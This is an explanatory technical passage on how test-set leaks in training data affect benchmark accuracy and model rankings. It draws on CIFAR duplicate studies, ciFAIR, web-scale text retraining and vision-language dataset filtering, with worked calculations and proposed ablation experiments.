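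Newer retraining studies of web-scale data concern text, and they too find little effect. *DataComp-LM* (2024) searched web pages for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It deleted questions that appeared with at least one of their answer options, along with the matching options, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 52.7% on MMLU and 78.4% on HellaSwag, no worse than before. Many of the deletions were false matches, but that doesn't weaken the result, since deleting too much text could only have lowered the scores.

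*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports scores for models retrained after a 13-gram search removed 0.14% to 0.19% of documents. Scores fell slightly for the English models. One French model did about as well as before, and another did better, which removing leaks can't explain. Differences of this size between training runs can hide the effect of a leak in any retraining study that reports only the total score, because a leak that affects 1% of the items can hardly change the total by more than one percentage point.

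## How much leaks in labelled training data raise accuracy and change rankings

A leaked test image with a label or an answer gives a model more to memorise than one with a web caption. Labelled leaks raise accuracy by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by two or three points on CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs. They hardly change the models' ranking, because all the models train on the same leaked images. Vision-language models train on different data from one another, so their ranking is less reliable.

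### Searching CIFAR for copies

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten broad categories, such as birds and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower ones, such as cockroaches and maple trees. The images come from Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million pictures that a program collected by entering nouns into image search engines. The web has many versions of popular photographs, so one version could end up in the training split and another in the test split.

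Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for such pairs in four steps:

1. They trained a small network to classify the training images and took embeddings from one of its last layers. Training included altered versions of each picture, which teaches the network to ignore small edits.
2. For each test image, a program found the training image with the most similar embedding.
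3. One person went through the pairs, starting with the most similar, and sorted them into four groups. Exact duplicates have almost identical pixels. Near-duplicates come from the same shot but differ in colour, position or scale. Very similar pairs are different pictures that a viewer can tell apart only at a second glance. All other pairs are simply different.
4. The person stopped after 20 different pairs in a row.

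They also searched for duplicates within each test split. In CIFAR-100, 891 test images had a duplicate in the training split and 104 had one in the test split, together 10% of the test images. In CIFAR-10, the counts were 286 and 39, or 3.3%. Only duplicates in the training split are leaks, so the leaked share p is 8.9% for CIFAR-100 and 2.9% for CIFAR-10.

Most of the pairs were near-duplicates, and CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates. The pairs were also spread unevenly across categories. The cockroach category, with only 100 test images, had 33 duplicates, while bowls, buses and forests had none. Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because it is harder to find 500 different pictures of maple trees than 5,000 of birds.

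ResNet-110, a standard network, misclassified 26.05% of all CIFAR-100 test images but only 2.9% of those with a counterpart in the training split. On CIFAR-10, its error was 5.26% overall and zero on the leaked images. Memorisation probably explains these gaps, because all the networks that Barz and Denzler tested were large enough to memorise the whole training split, including its difficult images. The leaked images may also be easier to classify, as in the web-scale comparisons. The low error on them suggests that their training counterparts almost always had the right label, unlike the ImageNet duplicates, whose conflicting labels lowered accuracy.

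### Replacing the copies with new images

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with other pictures from Tiny Images and called the new versions ciFAIR. They compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data to make sure it wasn't another duplicate. They then trained six networks on the unchanged training splits and scored them on the old and new test sets. The table gives the error rates.

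| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet-272-200 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

Error rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The 9% to 14% drop in accuracy given in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the error rate. ResNet-110's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.95% to 70.76%, a relative drop of only about 4%.

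The leak may not account for the whole rise. Let x be ResNet-110's error on the CIFAR-100 test images that have no counterpart in the training split. Its overall error is the weighted average of the two groups:

26.05 = 0.0891 × 2.9 + 0.9109 × x

This gives x ≈ 28.3%. Deleting the leaked images would therefore have raised the error by about 2.3 points, but replacing them raised it by 3.19 points, to 29.24%. For the error to reach that level, ResNet-110 must have misclassified about 38% of the replacements, so they must be harder than the images that stayed.

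The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a 5.4% error on the clean images. Deleting the leaked images would have raised the error by about 0.15 percentage points, while replacing them raised it by 0.51. ResNet-110 must have misclassified between 16% and 18% of the replacements.

The better estimate depends on how well the network would have done on the leaked images without the copies. The leak lowered the CIFAR-100 error by 2.3 points if those images were of average difficulty, or by 3.2 points if they were as hard as their replacements. Retraining ResNet-110 without the matching training images, which make up less than 2% of the training split, would show which estimate is better.

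### A second count for CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had already found that new pictures from Tiny Images tend to be harder. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 pictures. They followed the original labelling instructions and matched the mix of search terms behind each category, such as the share of bird pictures that came from each species name. ResNet-110 misclassified 6.5% of the original test images and 14.8% of the new ones, which is close to the 16% to 18% implied for the ciFAIR-10 replacements. Both teams tried to match the original images but seem to have picked harder ones, so the rise in error on ciFAIR probably overstates the effect of the leak.

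Recht and colleagues also checked whether leaks could explain the drop on their new test set. They found about 800 original test images, or 8%, with a near-duplicate in the training split, and most networks classified 99% to 100% of these correctly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a follow-up by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), works through the effect on a network with 93% accuracy, assuming that it gets every near-duplicate right:

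93 = 0.92 × C + 0.08 × 100

Accuracy on the clean images, C, is then about 92.4%, so the near-duplicates had raised the score by 0.6 points. But such networks lost 8 to 9 points on the new test set, and Recht and colleagues attribute most of that drop to slightly harder images.

Their count of 800 is almost three times the 286 that Barz and Denzler found. One likely reason is that Recht and colleagues inspected more candidates. For each test image, they looked at the ten nearest neighbours by pixel difference and the ten nearest by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Barz and Denzler looked only at the nearest training image by embedding. They would have missed any copy that ranked second, and any that came after the point in the list where the annotator stopped.

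The definitions also differ. Recht and colleagues counted two pictures as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for small shifts and for changes in zoom, colour and stretching. That can include separate photographs, which Barz and Denzler accepted only if they were hard to tell apart. They mention the higher count but don't compare the two sets of images, so it's unclear how much each difference contributed. The choice has little effect on the conclusion, because 286 leaked images would have raised the score by 0.2 points instead of 0.6.

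### Why the order hardly changed

The six networks ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100 before and after the replacement. On CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 and DenseNet-BC swapped places, but they had been only 0.01 percentage points apart, a difference of one image in 10,000.

The inflation formula explains why a shared leak has so little effect on the order. Suppose two models, A and B, train on the same leaked images and have the same accuracy on them. That part of the score is then equal for both, and the difference between their reported accuracies is

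R_A − R_B = (1 − p)(C_A − C_B)

The leak shrinks the better model's lead but can't reverse it. On ciFAIR-100, PyramidNet leads Plain-11 by 11.96 points. With 8.9% of the test images leaked, the formula predicts a lead of 10.9 points on the original CIFAR-100 test set, and the measured lead was 10.77.

Rankings also changed little on the new CIFAR-10 test set. Of the 30 models in the 2018 comparison, none moved more than four places, and many had started within a few tenths of a point of each other. The better models lost less accuracy, so the gaps between models grew. According to the 2019 paper, each extra point on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Removing a shared leak of 8% would widen the gaps by a factor of only 1 / 0.92, or 1.09, so most of the widening must have another cause, such as the harder images.

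The formula assumes that both models memorise the leaked images equally well. Barz and Denzler warn that differences in memorisation may have put smaller models at a disadvantage. Suppose a small network has the same 28.3% error as ResNet-110 on the clean CIFAR-100 images but memorises nothing, and the leaked images are of average difficulty. Its error on the whole test set would be 28.3%, compared with 26.05% for ResNet-110, so it would look 2.3 points worse despite being just as good on new images. Its developers might never publish it. A comparison of six large networks can't reveal this disadvantage, because they all memorise well.

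### Unequal leaks in vision-language training data

Developers of vision-language models choose their own mixtures of training data, so one model may have trained on many more test items than another. Wiedmann and colleagues measured this for their own FineVision and three other open mixtures. They used SSCD with a threshold of 0.95 to flag training images that matched an image in any of the 66 benchmarks. They then trained a small, 460-million-parameter model on each mixture with and without the flagged images. The table gives the model's average scores on 11 benchmarks.

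| Training mixture | Images | Share flagged | Average score, full mixture | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 38.9% | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 35.9% | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 44.6% | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 49.6% | 1.6 points |

Removing the flagged images didn't change the order of the mixtures, but Cambrian-7M lost 2.1 points more than FineVision, which widened FineVision's lead from about 5 points to about 7. If Cambrian-7M had started one point ahead, the removal would have put it behind FineVision. Published models are often closer together than that.

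FineVision has the lowest share of flagged images, partly because it is so large, but the largest number, about 176,000 compared with 61,000 in The Cauldron. Each model trained for the same number of steps, which amounts to less than two passes through FineVision but more passes through the smaller mixtures. Models using the smaller mixtures therefore trained on each flagged image more often, which may help explain their larger drops.

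The drops are uncertain. In an earlier announcement, Wiedmann and colleagues gave the same shares of flagged images as in the paper, but drops of 1.45 to 2.78 points. Cambrian-7M's drop was 2.78 points in the announcement and 3.7 in the paper. Neither source reports how much scores vary when the same training run is repeated.

The FineVision team released the dataset unfiltered because a match doesn't prove a leak, and their examples support this. Charts drawn from one template with different numbers scored just above the threshold, while copies of a hand drawing scored just below it. The paper calls the threshold a cautious choice that limits false matches, but the announcement says it still produced more false matches than misses. Because the paper's abstract lists decontamination among the steps in building FineVision, users could easily assume the released data are clean, but they have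 to remove the matches themselves.

### Leaked answers or lost practice?

The scores may have dropped because the models no longer had memorised answers, or because the filter removed useful training examples. The flagged images can include exact test items, which give away an answer, as well as test images with new questions and images that only look similar.

Memorised answers could explain the drops. If the leaked items were of average difficulty and the model got every one right, FineVision's drop would require about 3% of the test items to have leaked, and Cambrian-7M's about 6%. Wiedmann and colleagues report the share of training images that matched, not the share of test items, so their results don't show whether that many test items leaked. Deliberate leaks can produce large gains. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues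 (2025) raised a text model's average accuracy from 38.41% to 47.23% by adding items from six mathematics and science benchmarks to its fine-tuning data. Park and colleagues' deliberate leaks raised scores even more in vision-language models, though not when the leak made up only 0.1% of the data.

Other evidence suggests that scores fell because the models lost legitimate training examples. FineVision contains data from at least six of the 11 benchmarks, including ChartQA, DocVQA and ScienceQA. If a benchmark uses similar diagrams in its training and test splits, the filter removes legitimate training examples along with any leaks. According to the announcement, removing the flagged images lowered ScienceQA scores by 14.49% on average across the four mixtures, but OCRBench scores by only 1.08%. If these are percentage points, ScienceQA alone accounts for more than half of the average drop.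 This could be because ScienceQA had the most leaked answers or because it lost the most relevant training data.

Removing training data can lower scores even when the removed data contains no leaks. Wiedmann and colleagues also tried removing question-and-answer pairs that other models had rated as poor, for example because the answer was irrelevant. Training on the full dataset still gave the best average score. Many of these filters removed far more than 1% of the data, so the comparison is rough, but a drop in scores after filtering doesn't by itself prove that a model had memorised answers.

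A better experiment would train three versions of the model:

- one on the full mixture
- one without the flagged samples
- one without an equal number of unflagged samples, taken from the same subsets and covering the same tasks

The developer would then score each version separately on the matched test items and on the rest of the benchmark. If the model had only memorised answers, removing the flagged samples would lower accuracy on the matched items but not on the rest. If the flagged samples had taught it generally useful skills, removing them would lower accuracy on both groups.

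Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items have a match in the training data, and that removing the flagged samples lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on those items and from 60% to 58% on the others. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.4 points. The matched items fell by 28 points more than the others, which suggests that memorised answers account for 0.05 × 28 = 1.4 points of the drop. The other 2 points, more than half of the drop, would come from having less training data to learn from, which lowers accuracy across the whole benchmark.

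The third version of the model, trained with unflagged samples removed instead, tests whether ordinary examples are as useful as flagged ones. Leaked items can also be useful training examples, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with duplicates of test items. If removing unflagged samples lowers accuracy on the unmatched items as much as removing flagged ones does, the flagged samples were no more useful than other training examples. If it lowers accuracy less, the model had benefited from training on material unusually close to the test.

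The developer should also sort the flagged samples by their text and remove each group in a separate run. The first group would contain the test question in any wording, since paraphrases can raise scores about as much as the originals. The second would pair the test image with a different question, and the third would contain only look-alikes. If accuracy on the matched items falls only in the run without the first group, the model had probably memorised answers. If it also falls in the run without the second, training on a test image helps even when the question is different, and the joint rule would not remove that advantage.
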